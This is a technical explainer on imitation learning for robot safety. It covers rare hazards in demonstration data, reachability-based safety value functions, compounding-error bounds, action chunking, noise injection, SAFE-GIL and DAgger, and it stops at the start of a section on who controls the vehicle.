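# Learning from human demonstrations to avoid catastrophic failures in robots

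## Why safe demonstrations rarely show what must be avoided

Learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, is a family of methods for teaching a robot a behaviour from recordings of someone performing it, instead of from written rules. Engineers have applied it to robot arms, mobile robots, drones and self-driving cars. It suits tasks that people can do far more easily than they can describe, but it is less suited to teaching safety. Skilled demonstrators almost never let anyone get hurt, so their recordings contain few, and often no, examples of the harm that the robot most needs to avoid.

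The difficulty has become a practical problem as robots have begun to work among people. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, mentions delivery robots in hospital corridors and warehouse machines that work alongside staff. One such machine might be a wheeled robot that carries boxes down an aisle where people also walk. Its *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as its position, speed and load, and where nearby people are. An *action* is a command it can carry out, such as accelerating, braking or steering. A *policy* is the rule, today often a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to its next action. A *reward* is a number that scores each step, such as 100 points for a delivery and a small penalty for every second on the way.

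The *expert* is the person or controller that the robot learns from, usually a person with a joystick. The expert's behaviour need not be optimal. A *demonstration* is the log of one run by the expert, which records the sequence of states and the action the expert took in each.

Without an expert, the robot can use reinforcement learning, trying actions and shifting towards those that earn more reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) states that Q-learning, an early and influential algorithm of this kind, is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the robot keeps trying every action in every state. In the aisle, that includes driving into a person at full speed. A simulator makes these trials safe, but the robot can learn to avoid a hazard there only if someone has included it. The simulated physics must also be accurate. Gao, Gautam and colleagues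 (2026) warn in *Physical AI* that small errors are enough to make a grasp that works in simulation slip on the real robot.

### How often a hazard turns up in the data

Suppose that a person steps out from behind a shelf directly in front of the robot in one of every 10,000 runs on average, and that an operator records 1,000 runs. The probability that none of them contains this event is 0.9999^1000, or about 0.905, so there is roughly a 10% chance that the data include the hazard. Even with 10,000 recorded runs, the chance of missing it is more than a third.

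Harm is even rarer than the hazard, because an attentive operator who sees the person usually brakes in time. If she fails to do so in one such encounter out of 100, a collision happens once in a million runs, and the probability that 1,000 demonstrations contain one is about 0.1%. If the data include a person stepping out at all, which is unlikely, they almost certainly show only a hard stop. Recording for longer will eventually capture more people stepping out but few collisions, and hiring a better operator makes collisions rarer still.

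Human drivers have a fatal crash about once every 100 million miles on average, according to Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. They argue that a learner needs records of near misses as well as crashes, because it has to compare what fails with what works. In a near miss, the vehicle gets into danger and out again. A recording of an operator's hard stop is therefore valuable, if one exists.

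Including rare safety-relevant examples in the training data may not be enough. A neural network learns by repeatedly estimating a gradient, the direction in which to adjust its parameters, from a batch of examples. Let ρ be the fraction of examples that carry information about safety. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) proves that the variance of the ordinary gradient estimate is at least 1/ρ times the variance of an estimate that sets the contribution of every uninformative example to zero. If ρ is one in 10,000, the variance is at least 10,000 times as large, and the noise obscures the signal from the one useful example.

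The proof assumes that uninformative examples contribute nothing on average, and that the size of an example's contribution doesn't depend on whether the example is dangerous. Liu and Feng defend the second assumption mainly for the start of training, when the network's parameters are still random, and they say they made both assumptions to simplify the theory. The factor of 10,000 is therefore not a forecast for any particular robot. The direction of the effect is hard to dispute, though, and Liu and Feng also point out that as a system gets safer, it produces fewer of the events it could learn from to become safer still.

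The way people assemble robot data adds to the shortage. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists recordings of failure and recovery among the signals that remain scarce. Some pipelines remove failures on purpose. MimicGen, a system that Gao and colleagues describe, turned about 200 human demonstrations into more than 50,000 by adapting them to new object positions, running them, and keeping the runs that succeeded. Gao and colleagues note that this filter biases the result towards behaviour that was already feasible. The RoboMIND dataset, by contrast, has 107,000 trajectories that people recorded by remote control and 5,000 real failures with their causes labelled. But laboratories can only collect failures this way when the harm is minor, as with dropped cups, and not when people would be injured.

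### Catastrophic and merely undesirable outcomes

A *catastrophe* is an outcome that nobody can undo, such as an injury to a person. A late delivery or a scuffed box is undesirable but not catastrophic, because somebody can apologise or replace the box. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (Hanslope and Aitchison, 2023) is based on this distinction and cites, among other cases, a chess-playing robot that broke its seven-year-old opponent's finger in 2022.

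An average score can hide the difference between frequent minor damage and rare serious harm. Suppose the warehouse robot earns 100 points per delivery. Policy A scuffs a box in one delivery out of five and loses 5 points each time. Policy B never scuffs a box, but it injures a person once in 10,000 deliveries and loses 10,000 points when it does. Both have an expected reward of 99 points per delivery. In a trial of 1,000 deliveries, policy B would most likely injure nobody, average 100 points and look better than policy A.

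Raising the penalty helps up to a point. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a collision penalty of −100 as an example and lists reasons a robot may still collide: it can earn more reward elsewhere, the penalty is badly scaled, or its learned estimate of future reward is wrong in situations it has seldom met. The first can happen even when the robot makes no error. If a shortcut through a group of people saves 2 points and carries a 1% chance of a collision, the expected penalty is 1 point, so the robot earns more reward on average by taking the shortcut. A large enough penalty would make this shortcut a net loss, but the designer has to know how large, and a robot that infers its rewards from demonstrations has to infer the penalty from data without collisions.

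Tests of current robots show that they can complete a task and still act unsafely. Many of these robots run on vision-language-action models, large models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on 200 simulated household tasks, using a separate automatic monitor to check each task's safety rules. Between 6% and 21% of the successful runs broke a rule. Two policies with nearly the same success rate differed by six percentage points in how often their successful runs broke a rule, which a success score alone would not show. *SafeStage* (2026) evaluated four policies under its own tasks and requirements and found that 70.84% of successful runs were unsafe.

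The two benchmarks set different rules, so their percentages are not comparable, and neither is a rate of catastrophic failure. The violations in MANIGUARD include spilling, tipping something over and doing steps in a forbidden order, and a person could clean up or correct most of these. The percentages are evidence of how people measure robots more than of how often robots cause irreversible harm.

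### When a collision becomes unavoidable

Even a complete record of collisions would omit the earlier states that made them unavoidable, since a robot usually loses the ability to avoid a collision before contact. Derajić considers the simplest case, a robot with limited braking that moves in a straight line towards a wall. The same calculation applies if the wall is replaced by a person standing still. From speed $v$, with maximum deceleration $a$, the robot needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop. At 2 m/s with a maximum deceleration of 2 m/s², that distance is 1 m.

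The *failure set* contains the states in which the catastrophe has already happened, which here means contact with the person. The *backward reachable tube* contains the states from which the robot can no longer avoid the catastrophe, including the failure set. At 2 m/s, the tube includes every state in which the robot is less than 1 m from the person. A robot 60 cm away at that speed is therefore in the tube but not yet in the failure set. Its distance sensor still measures free space ahead, but even with full braking it will hit the person at about 1.3 m/s.

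The failure set stays the same however the robot drives, but the tube changes with the robot's speed. It begins 25 cm from the person at 1 m/s and 2.25 m away at 3 m/s. A heavy load that halves the available deceleration doubles the stopping distance. Room to swerve makes the tube smaller, while a person walking towards the robot makes it larger. A collision may therefore already be unavoidable at a distance that looks comfortable.

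A single function can express all this. The *safety value function* gives, for each state, the closest approach to failure that the robot will make if it uses the best available control from then on:

$$V(x) = \max_{\text{controls}} \; \min_{t \ge 0} \; c(x(t))$$

Here $x$ is the present state, $x(t)$ is the state a time $t$ later, and $c$ is the distance to the person, with negative values for overlap. The minimum picks out the worst moment of a manoeuvre, and the maximum picks the manoeuvre whose worst moment is least bad. In the aisle that manoeuvre is full braking, so for a robot that approaches from distance $p$ the formula reduces to

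$$V = p - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

When the robot is 3 m away and moving at 2 m/s, $V$ is 2 m, meaning that it can stop with 2 m to spare. At the same speed, $V$ is 0.5 m from 1.5 m away and −0.4 m from 0.6 m away, where the robot has 0.4 m too little room to stop. The tube is the set of states where $V$ is negative. The difference between the measured distance and $V$ is the braking distance, which is 1 m at this speed.

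The definition can allow for disturbances such as slippery floors and moving people. *SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) computes $V$ by assuming that a disturbance of limited size always pushes the robot towards failure. The tube then grows to include states from which the robot would escape only if the disturbance were less harmful than assumed.

For demonstrations, the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, matters more than the failure set. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) explains that an expert who never fails can never have been inside the tube, because failure follows from there whatever the expert does. Safe recordings of the warehouse robot therefore never show it colliding with an obstacle or driving at 2 m/s through the last metre before one.

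In practice, the gap in the data is wider than that. An operator who always slows down 3 m from a person never records full-speed driving between 3 m and 1 m away. A robot arriving too fast could still avoid a collision in that range, and an example of hard braking would help most there. More recordings by the same operator do not fill this gap. Ciftci and colleagues saw this in a simulation of a wheeled robot among obstacles, where the expert never encountered some safety-critical states even as the number of demonstrations grew.

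MANIGUARD hints at the same thing on a larger scale. Peng and colleagues released 8,000 demonstrations that had all passed the safety monitor, and trained existing models further on them. The rate of safe task completion rose from near zero to between 7.5% and 29.8%. But the robot still broke a rule in 21% to 42% of the runs in which it engaged with the task, and adding more of the same demonstrations did not eliminate these violations. The lack of dangerous examples could explain them, but so could clumsiness on difficult tasks.

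### Uses of demonstrations, and two alternatives

*Behaviour cloning*, the most direct use of demonstrations, trains a policy to copy the expert's action in each recorded state. It needs no reward or description of the hazard, but it relies on the robot staying near the recorded states. Small copying mistakes can carry the robot away from them, a problem known as compounding error. The policy still outputs an action in states without recordings, but nothing in its training has made that action safe.

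*Inverse reinforcement learning*, or IRL, infers a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour. The robot can then use it to work out what to do in a new aisle. However, many reward functions usually explain the same behaviour. An operator who keeps well away from people might be avoiding a penalty of 100 points or of 100,000. Hanslope and Aitchison argue that this ambiguity often makes it impossible to tell a catastrophe from a nuisance.

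*Inverse constraint learning* starts from a known reward and infers what the expert treats as forbidden. It looks for actions that would earn more reward but that the expert never takes. If cutting through the packing area would save 20 seconds on every delivery and no operator ever does it, the area is probably off limits. The method can work without any recorded accidents. It assumes that the reward is correct and that the expert had a reason for avoiding the action, though an operator may simply not know the shortcut.

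People can also specify the hazard directly. In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the designer defines a safety cost separate from the reward, for instance 1 for every contact with a person, and the robot learns by trial and error to maximize reward while keeping the expected cost per run below a budget. Extra reward cannot make up for exceeding the budget, which answers the objection about the shortcut. But the budget limits only the average cost, and *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can stay within it and still take isolated unsafe actions. A budget of 0.001 contacts per run permits an average of one contact per 1,000 runs, and that one contact could seriously injure someone.

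A *safety filter* acts later, while the robot is running. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes it as an automated process that continuously monitors the system and changes a proposed action if that action would compromise future safety. The policy proposing the actions can come from any of the methods above. For the warehouse robot, the filter could pass every command as long as $V$ stays positive and apply full braking when it is about to reach zero. The filter needs no demonstrations of danger because it relies on a stated failure set, a model of how the robot moves, and sensors that detect the person in time. An error in any of these carries over into the filter's decisions. If the floor is wet and the true maximum deceleration is 1 m/s² instead of the assumed 2 m/s², a robot at 2 m/s needs 2 m to stop, and the filter starts to brake a metre too late.

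## A cloned controller that drifts into unsafe states

Behaviour cloning trains a policy on states that the expert visited, and engineers usually test it on more such states. But once the policy controls the robot, its own actions determine which states come next. Suppose the warehouse robot learned from an operator who always kept to the middle of the aisle, and it steers slightly too far to the left. After a few seconds it is 20 cm off centre, a position that none of the recordings cover. Its next command is close to a guess and may take it further towards the shelves. This compounding error can make a policy crash the robot even though it copies the recordings almost perfectly.

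In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) isolated the effect in a simulated robot arm. Their demonstrations came from a script that mimics human movement and can generate unlimited new ones. They trained several policies on the same information and changed only the scale of the inputs, for example by multiplying the position coordinates by 0.1 or 10. The policies had nearly the same errors on demonstration data, but their success rates differed substantially. Park and Levine then compared each policy's actions with the script's in the states the policy itself had reached. These errors differed between policies and tracked success better than the errors on demonstration data did.

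### The classical bound

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) calculated how much harm this drift can do. Let a run have $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's at step $t$, in the states that the expert visits, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over all steps.

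Until its first mistake, the policy acts exactly as the expert would, so it passes through the same states. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. In the worst case the robot never gets back on course, and each of the remaining $T-t+1$ steps costs 1 more than it would have cost the expert. Adding this up over all the steps gives

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

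where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's. One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from how long its consequences can last.

A policy with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of erring at each step has a 63% chance ($1 - 0.999^{1000}$) of erring at least once in 1,000 steps. If the robot never recovers from an error, it spends an average of 4.9 steps off course in a 100-step run and 18.8 in a 200-step run, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the time off course. In a 1,000-step run, the average is 368. The bound for that run is 1,000 steps, which is uninformative because the run has only 1,000 steps.

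The quadratic growth does occur in some problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites a sequence-prediction example in which each output depends on the one before. By the paper's formula, a predictor that makes one error in 1,000 outputs when given the correct previous output can make about 284 errors in 1,000 when it has to use its own previous output.

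The extra cost grows more slowly with $T$ if mistakes are easy to repair. Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is the error probability in the states the policy itself visits, and that one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most $uT\varepsilon$, which is linear in $T$ when $u$ is a small constant. Bumping a shelf at walking pace might be a mistake with a small $u$. But if an action carries the robot into the backward reachable tube, even the expert cannot prevent the collision. In that case $u$ can be as large as $T$, so the bound can reach $T^2\varepsilon$ and no longer guarantees slower growth.

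### When the length of the run stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the quadratic growth is partly a product of how one trains the policy and analyses it. The classical analysis counts wrong actions. They instead study the logarithmic loss, which many practitioners use already. If the policy gave probability $p$ to the action that the expert took, the loss is $\log(1/p)$. For a deterministic expert, one who always acts the same way in the same state, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

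$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward instead of the cost, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ is the maximum total reward for a run, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses from. The length of the run does not appear in the formula.

The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. A run controlled by the policy and a run controlled by the expert are the same until the first disagreement, so the probability of a disagreement somewhere in the run is the same whichever of them controls it. The error bound therefore does not get worse when the analysis moves from the expert's states to the policy's. A longer run gives the policy more chances to err, but each demonstration also contains more actions that can rule out bad candidate policies, and these effects cancel.

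The result requires the expert's policy to be among the candidates. It also requires the policy to use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical networks do, because otherwise the number of candidates grows with the length of the run. If the robot can earn reward at every step, $R$ grows with $T$ and the bound becomes linear. A human operator who sometimes passes a pallet on the left and sometimes on the right is not deterministic. For such experts, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with $T^2$ when every step can earn reward.

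Even under the best conditions, the guarantee is weak for rare harm. If a run earns a reward of 1 when nobody gets hurt and 0 otherwise, then $R = 1$. With a million candidate policies, $\delta$ = 5%, and 1,000 demonstrations, the bound guarantees only that the policy's probability of injuring someone is at most 14 percentage points above the expert's. Lowering that bound to one in 10,000 takes 1.4 million demonstrations. A neural network can represent vastly more than a million policies, so the same guarantee would require even more demonstrations.

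### Continuous actions and exponential growth

Steering and braking commands vary continuously, so counting wrong actions no longer makes sense. If the expert steers by 2.000 degrees and the policy by 2.001, the actions differ even though the copy is excellent. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which a learner's error shrinks to about $1/n$ after $n$ examples while the probability of an exact match stays at zero. The guarantee by Foster and colleagues needs exact matches to become likely, so it gives no assurance here. The outcome depends instead on whether the robot's motion makes a small deviation shrink or grow.

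Control engineers call a system *stable* if the effect of a push fades over time. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that an expert can be hard to copy even when both the robot and the expert are stable. Their proof constructs two robots that look identical in the demonstrations.

Let $d$ be a deviation in a direction the expert never strays, and let the policy correct it by adding $a \cdot d$. For one permitted choice of the constants in the proof, the deviation one step later is $(1.5 + a)\,d$ on the first robot and $(a - 0.875)\,d$ on the second. The first robot's expert uses $a = -1.5$ and the second's uses $a = 0.875$, so each would cancel the deviation in one step. But no demonstration contains such a deviation, so the learner cannot determine $a$ from the recordings. The two multipliers always differ by 2.375, so whatever $a$ the learner chooses, at least one multiplier has an absolute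 value of 1.1875 or more. On that robot, an error of 1 mm grows to almost 1 m or more in 40 steps.

Both robots are stable without control and under their own expert's control. On the first robot, a deviation in one direction normally dies out through its effect on another direction. A policy that copies the expert's recorded actions removes this connection but doesn't make the correction that the expert would have made.

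In the general theorem, the error during a run is at least on the order of $1.05^T$ times the best achievable error on the expert's data, up to a fixed ceiling. For $T = 100$, that factor is about 130. The theorem covers methods that learn only from the expert's recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning without further trials. It assumes that the learner doesn't know the robot's dynamics, the rule by which an action changes the robot's state, and that the resulting policy is smooth, has no memory, and adds either no randomness or the same randomness in every state. For robots that are unstable without control, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error grows as $2^T$ in the worst case, for any kind of policy.

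In simulations of the stable construction, the error on held-out demonstrations fell as training went on, but the deviation during actual runs rose. Random actions kept the system closer to its target than any of the learned policies did.

This does not contradict Foster and colleagues, because both theorems are correct under their own assumptions. An engineer could make the discrete theory apply by rounding every steering angle to a fixed grid, but the rounding error can itself compound exponentially. Not every robot with continuous actions has this problem. Foster and colleagues cloned an expert for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker with continuous controls, and found that the loss in normalized reward did not depend on the length of the run. The exponential result shows that errors can compound exponentially in some systems that look harmless, and that a low error on the expert's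 data cannot rule this out.

### Acting in chunks

The first of these theorems doesn't cover many current robot policies, because they use *action chunking*. The policy predicts a sequence of actions from a single observation, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the policy gets another observation. In Park and Levine's benchmark, policies that predicted one action at a time almost completely failed on two basic tasks, even with unlimited demonstrations, while policies that carried out 25 actions at a time did far better.

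Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain this through stability. During a chunk, the policy does not respond to the robot's latest deviation, so it cannot amplify that deviation, and a stable robot's own motion shrinks it before the next chunk begins. They prove that if the robot is stable without control and the chunks are long enough, the error during a run stays within a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the run. This guarantee requires the robot to carry out the chunk rather than only its first action.

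A robot arm often meets the stability condition because a fast low-level controller pulls it towards the position the policy commands. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, does not meet the condition, and Zhang and colleagues found that chunking was disastrous on it.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, dispute part of this account. In their tests on 90 simulated manipulation tasks from the Libero benchmark, policies that chose a new action at every step, but based it on an observation from several steps earlier, did as well as chunking. An older observation comes from before the latest mistakes, so it tends to look more like the demonstrations. They prove that, for smooth, deterministic dynamics, either a chunk or a delay of $k$ steps reduces the worst-case growth factor from $2^T$ to about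 $(k+1)^{T/k}$. With $T = 100$ and $k = 10$, the factor falls from about $10^{30}$ to 26 billion, which is still too large to give a usable guarantee.

The human demonstrators also paused for several steps before pulling open a drawer, while almost nothing in the scene changed. A policy that acts only on the current observation has no record of how long it has paused, but a chunk can include the whole pause. On four tasks from another benchmark, Robomimic, delayed policies performed worse than chunked ones. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the difference to chunked policies learning to predict the same action from several different earlier observations, which works like averaging the predictions of several models.

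Chunking is a safety risk because it can delay a robot's reaction to new hazards. Park and Levine's arm receives 50 commands per second, so a chunk of 25 lasts half a second. If the warehouse robot did the same at 2 m/s, it could travel 1 m before it used a new camera image, and it would then need another metre to brake. It would hit a person who stepped out 1.5 m ahead just after a chunk began, whereas a robot that reacted at once would stop in time. Chunking also adds no training data, so a policy trained without examples of hard braking will not learn it by predicting further ahead.

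### Adding random noise to the demonstrations

If a robot is unstable without control and the data come only from the expert's ordinary runs, no training method can avoid the exponential worst case. *Noise injection* changes the data instead. A computer adds a small random disturbance to each of the expert's commands before the robot carries it out. The robot strays a little, the expert brings it back, and the recording includes the correction.

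Zhang and colleagues analyse a simple version of this. They collect half the runs normally and half with noise of a fixed size, then train by ordinary behaviour cloning. This keeps the error during a run at most proportional to $T$ times the error on the mixed data, when it could otherwise grow exponentially. Their proof assumes that the robot's dynamics and the policies are smooth, and that the expert can recover from small pushes. The method does not require anyone to define a collision, or to run the learned policy before the data are complete.

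The recording must contain the expert's command without the added noise. On HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues found that training on the clean commands improved performance, while training on the noisy ones was catastrophic. Some runs also need to be free of noise, because a disturbed robot follows a slightly different path on average, and the training data must still include the normal one. With enough noise, the method performed about as well as DAgger, which repeatedly asks the expert to label states the learned policy has reached.

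Random noise mostly keeps the robot near the expert's usual path. Suppose the computer pushes the warehouse robot 1 cm sideways at each step and the operator does nothing. After 100 pushes in random directions, the robot is typically about 10 cm from where it would have been, whereas 100 pushes in the same direction move it 1 m. An attentive operator corrects even the 10 cm. If she normally keeps the robot 3 m from people, random noise will seldom produce a recording of it moving at full speed 1.5 m from someone.

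### SAFE-GIL: pushing the expert towards danger

SAFE-GIL, the method by Ciftci and colleagues, uses disturbances that all push towards the hazard. It requires a failure set, such as the space occupied by obstacles, and an approximate model of the robot's motion. From these, a computer calculates the safety value function $V$, allowing for a worst-case disturbance of size up to $\bar d$. In a given state $x$, where the expert commands $u$, the method picks the disturbance that makes $V$ fall fastest:

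$$d^*(x) = \arg\min_{|d| \le \bar d} \; \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x, u+d)$$

The function $f$ gives the rate at which the state changes, and $\nabla V$ is the direction in which $V$ rises most steeply. Their product is the rate at which the safety margin changes, and the disturbance makes this rate as negative as possible.

At every step of a demonstration, the computer draws a new limit $\bar d$ at random between zero and a chosen maximum, calculates the disturbance, and adds it to the expert's command. The robot executes the sum, but the log stores only the expert's command. Varying the limit keeps the robot from being driven close to failure every time, so the demonstrations cover a wider range of situations. The policy is then trained by ordinary behaviour cloning and needs neither $V$ nor the model when it runs.

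In the aisle, $V = p - v^2/(2a)$ falls as the robot speeds up, so the disturbance pushes it forward. An operator approaching a dummy starts to slow down 3 m away, as usual, but the robot slows less than she intended and she has to brake hard at 1.5 m. Her log now contains hard braking from a position she would never have chosen. The disturbance imitates a mistake the cloned policy might make later, and her braking demonstrates how to correct it where a mistake would be most dangerous.

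Ciftci and colleagues first tested this on a simulated wheeled robot that moved at 1 m/s among obstacles. The expert was a planning program instead of a person. They tried maximum disturbances of 20%, 40% and 60% of the robot's turning limit, and ran the resulting policies from 100 random starting points. The collision rates were 19%, 11% and 7%, respectively. In the runs that ended safely, the quantity the expert was trying to minimize rose by about 6% from the weakest disturbance to the strongest.

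The second test of SAFE-GIL used an aircraft taxiing down a simulated runway. The expert was a controller that received the aircraft's exact position, while the learner had only images from a camera on the wing. With maximum disturbances of 0.1 and 0.3 radians per second, against a steering limit of 1, the aircraft left the runway in 66% and 63% of runs. At 0.5, the rate dropped to 11%. But in runs that stayed on the runway, the mean squared distance from the centreline was 48% higher with the largest disturbance than with the smallest. A fixed number of recordings covers a limited range of situations, and SAFE-GIL uses more of them for emergencies, leaving fewer that show how to follow the centreline well.

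In the third test, a human expert used a game controller to fly a small, real quadrotor between cylindrical obstacles. Ciftci and colleagues then tested each policy on the quadrotor five times in each of four obstacle layouts, two of which were new to the policy.

| Obstacle layout | Collisions, plain behaviour cloning | Collisions, SAFE-GIL |
|---|---:|---:|
| One obstacle in each of two rows | 20% | 0% |
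| Two in each row | 60% | 0% |
| Two, then three (new) | 60% | 0% |
| Two in each row, rows closer together (new) | 80% | 0% |

Altogether, plain cloning crashed in 11 of 20 flights, and SAFE-GIL crashed in none of its 20. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The result is much weaker evidence that SAFE-GIL is safe in absolute terms, because 20 flights without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of almost 14% at the 95% confidence level.

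Ciftci and colleagues also tried undirected noise in both simulations, including DART, which estimates from the learner's errors how to shape random noise, but none of these alternatives made the policies safer. Zhang and colleagues report good results for random noise, but they measured something different. They wanted a policy that stays close to the expert's path, which random noise teaches well if the remaining errors are small. Ciftci and colleagues counted collisions, and their method's advantage was largest with few demonstrations, when errors are big enough to carry the robot beyond the region that random noise explores. Smoothness may also matter, since an expert heading straight for an obstacle has to choose abruptly between left and right.

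Of the two methods, only undirected noise can be used when nobody can specify the hazard. SAFE-GIL will push a robot towards known obstacles, but it will not record how to handle a spill on the floor if the failure set and the model leave spills out. The model need not be exact. SAFE-GIL worked on the quadrotor even though the model ignored the delay between a command and the resulting tilt. Computing $V$ on a grid becomes impractical for robots with many moving parts, so for the quadrotor Ciftci and colleagues approximated it with a neural network.

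### Can the expert recover, and should anyone make her try?

SAFE-GIL depends on the expert being able to recover from the dangerous situations that the method creates. Ciftci and colleagues acknowledge that the expert may fail to do so if the disturbance is too strong, and they found that limiting it to 20–30% of the robot's control range gave the best balance between safety and performance. They suggest adding a run-time safety filter during data collection to prevent failures that the expert cannot.

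A human may be unable to recover even when $V$ is positive, because the calculation assumes a perfect controller that reacts immediately. Suppose the warehouse robot is moving toward an obstacle at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², while a disturbance pushes it forward at 0.5 m/s². A perfect controller can still brake at a net 1.5 m/s² and stop within 1.33 m. If an operator takes half a second to react, the robot first accelerates to 2.25 m/s, and she needs about 2.75 m in total to stop. If the obstacle is between those two distances away, $V$ is positive but she will hit it. SAFE-GIL keeps pushing the robot in such states because it draws the limit $\bar d$ without regard to $V$. A designer could choose a lower maximum for $\bar d$ so that she ends up in these states less often, but this would produce fewer recordings close to danger.

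The demonstrator's recoveries also have to be good, because behaviour cloning reproduces a panicked swerve as faithfully as a well-judged one. A person who feels the robot pulling to the left may hold the joystick to the right to compensate, but the log records only the command, not the pull. A policy that copies that command could oversteer in normal driving. The planning program in the wheeled-robot test avoided this problem because it responded only to the robot's state. The quadrotor pilot could have introduced it, but the pilot's demonstrations still led to no collisions in a small test.

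Whether it is acceptable to create danger deliberately depends on what the robot might hit. The only hardware experiment used a small quadrotor and stationary cylinders, so a failed recovery would probably have damaged the machine. It would be unacceptable to push a loaded warehouse robot towards a person to test how well the operator brakes. The obvious substitutes are a simulator, a soft dummy, or an empty patch of floor that the computer treats as occupied. These remove the risk of injury, but an operator may brake later for a dummy than for a person, and a dummy does not jump aside or step into the robot's path.

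## Learning from drivers who take over from the car

Noise injection and SAFE-GIL push the expert off her usual path and record how she gets back. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, uses the learner's own mistakes. The partly trained policy controls the robot, and the expert supplies the correct action for every state the robot reaches. The training data then cover the states where this policy makes mistakes, which artificial disturbances can only approximate. The drawback is that a partly trained policy has to control a real machine.

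### DAgger step by step

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger in the same paper as the $uT\varepsilon$ bound. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and behaviour cloning turns the recordings into a first policy.
2. This policy controls the robot for one or more runs. In some versions, a weighted coin toss at every step lets the expert act instead with probability $\beta$, which shrinks from round to round.
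3. For every state in these runs, the expert gives the action she would have taken.
4. The new examples join all the earlier ones, and training on the whole collection produces the next policy.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In the $uT\varepsilon$ bound, $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the cost, and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the states the policy itself visits. DAgger is a way to find a policy with a low $\varepsilon$.

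It isn't obvious that it should succeed, since each policy trains on states that its predecessors reached and may itself go somewhere new. Ross and colleagues treat the rounds as a repeated game. In each round the learner commits to a policy and pays that policy's average error in the states it reaches. Retraining on all the data amounts to choosing the policy that would have paid least so far. Under the paper's assumptions, a learner that does this ends up paying on average about as much as the best single policy in hindsight, whose average error is $\varepsilon_N$. At least one policy in the sequence paid no more than the average, and it did so in its own states. For that policy,

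$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

where $O(1)$ is a term that does not grow with $T$. In a run of 1,000 steps with $u = 5$ and $\varepsilon_N = 0.001$, the main term is 5, compared with 1,000 for the quadratic bound. The proof needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, which could mean thousands here.

The proof also assumes a bowl-shaped loss function, which neural networks generally do not have, and a policy that can copy the expert well in all the states collected. The expert must also be able to recover from the learner's mistakes, because once the learner is inside the backward reachable tube, even a correct label cannot prevent failure.

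In practice DAgger often needs few rounds. Ross and colleagues tested it with a human expert on a racing game whose track floats in space. A policy that learned only from the expert's laps kept falling off, no matter how many laps it trained on, because the laps were nearly all alike. DAgger added one lap of new labels per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off. The falls during training did no harm because the game put the kart back on the track.

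### The danger of labelling a moving robot

Using DAgger on a real vehicle is risky because it lets an unfinished policy drive. The labels it collects from the human driver may also be poor. A driver normally feels the effect of each correction and adjusts it, but while the policy is driving, her steering has no effect, so she cannot tell how much to steer.

*Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012) describes this problem on a real drone. The pilot could easily choose between left and right but found it hard to judge how sharply to turn, and he could react late when the drone suddenly turned towards a tree. He therefore labelled the video afterwards, playing it at a third of its original speed. This can improve the labels, but the drone still has to fly towards the tree to produce the video.

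Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that when control passes at random between the human and the learned policy, the frequent switching can make a vehicle feel slow to respond, which leads people to overcorrect. Alternating between two stable controllers can even produce an unstable system. They ran DAgger with $\beta$ starting at 0.85 and multiplied by 0.85 each round, so by the fifth round the human controlled only 44% of the steps. In simulation, the DAgger-trained policy drove erratically in the later rounds, and they suspect that worse labels caused this.

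### Deciding who is in control

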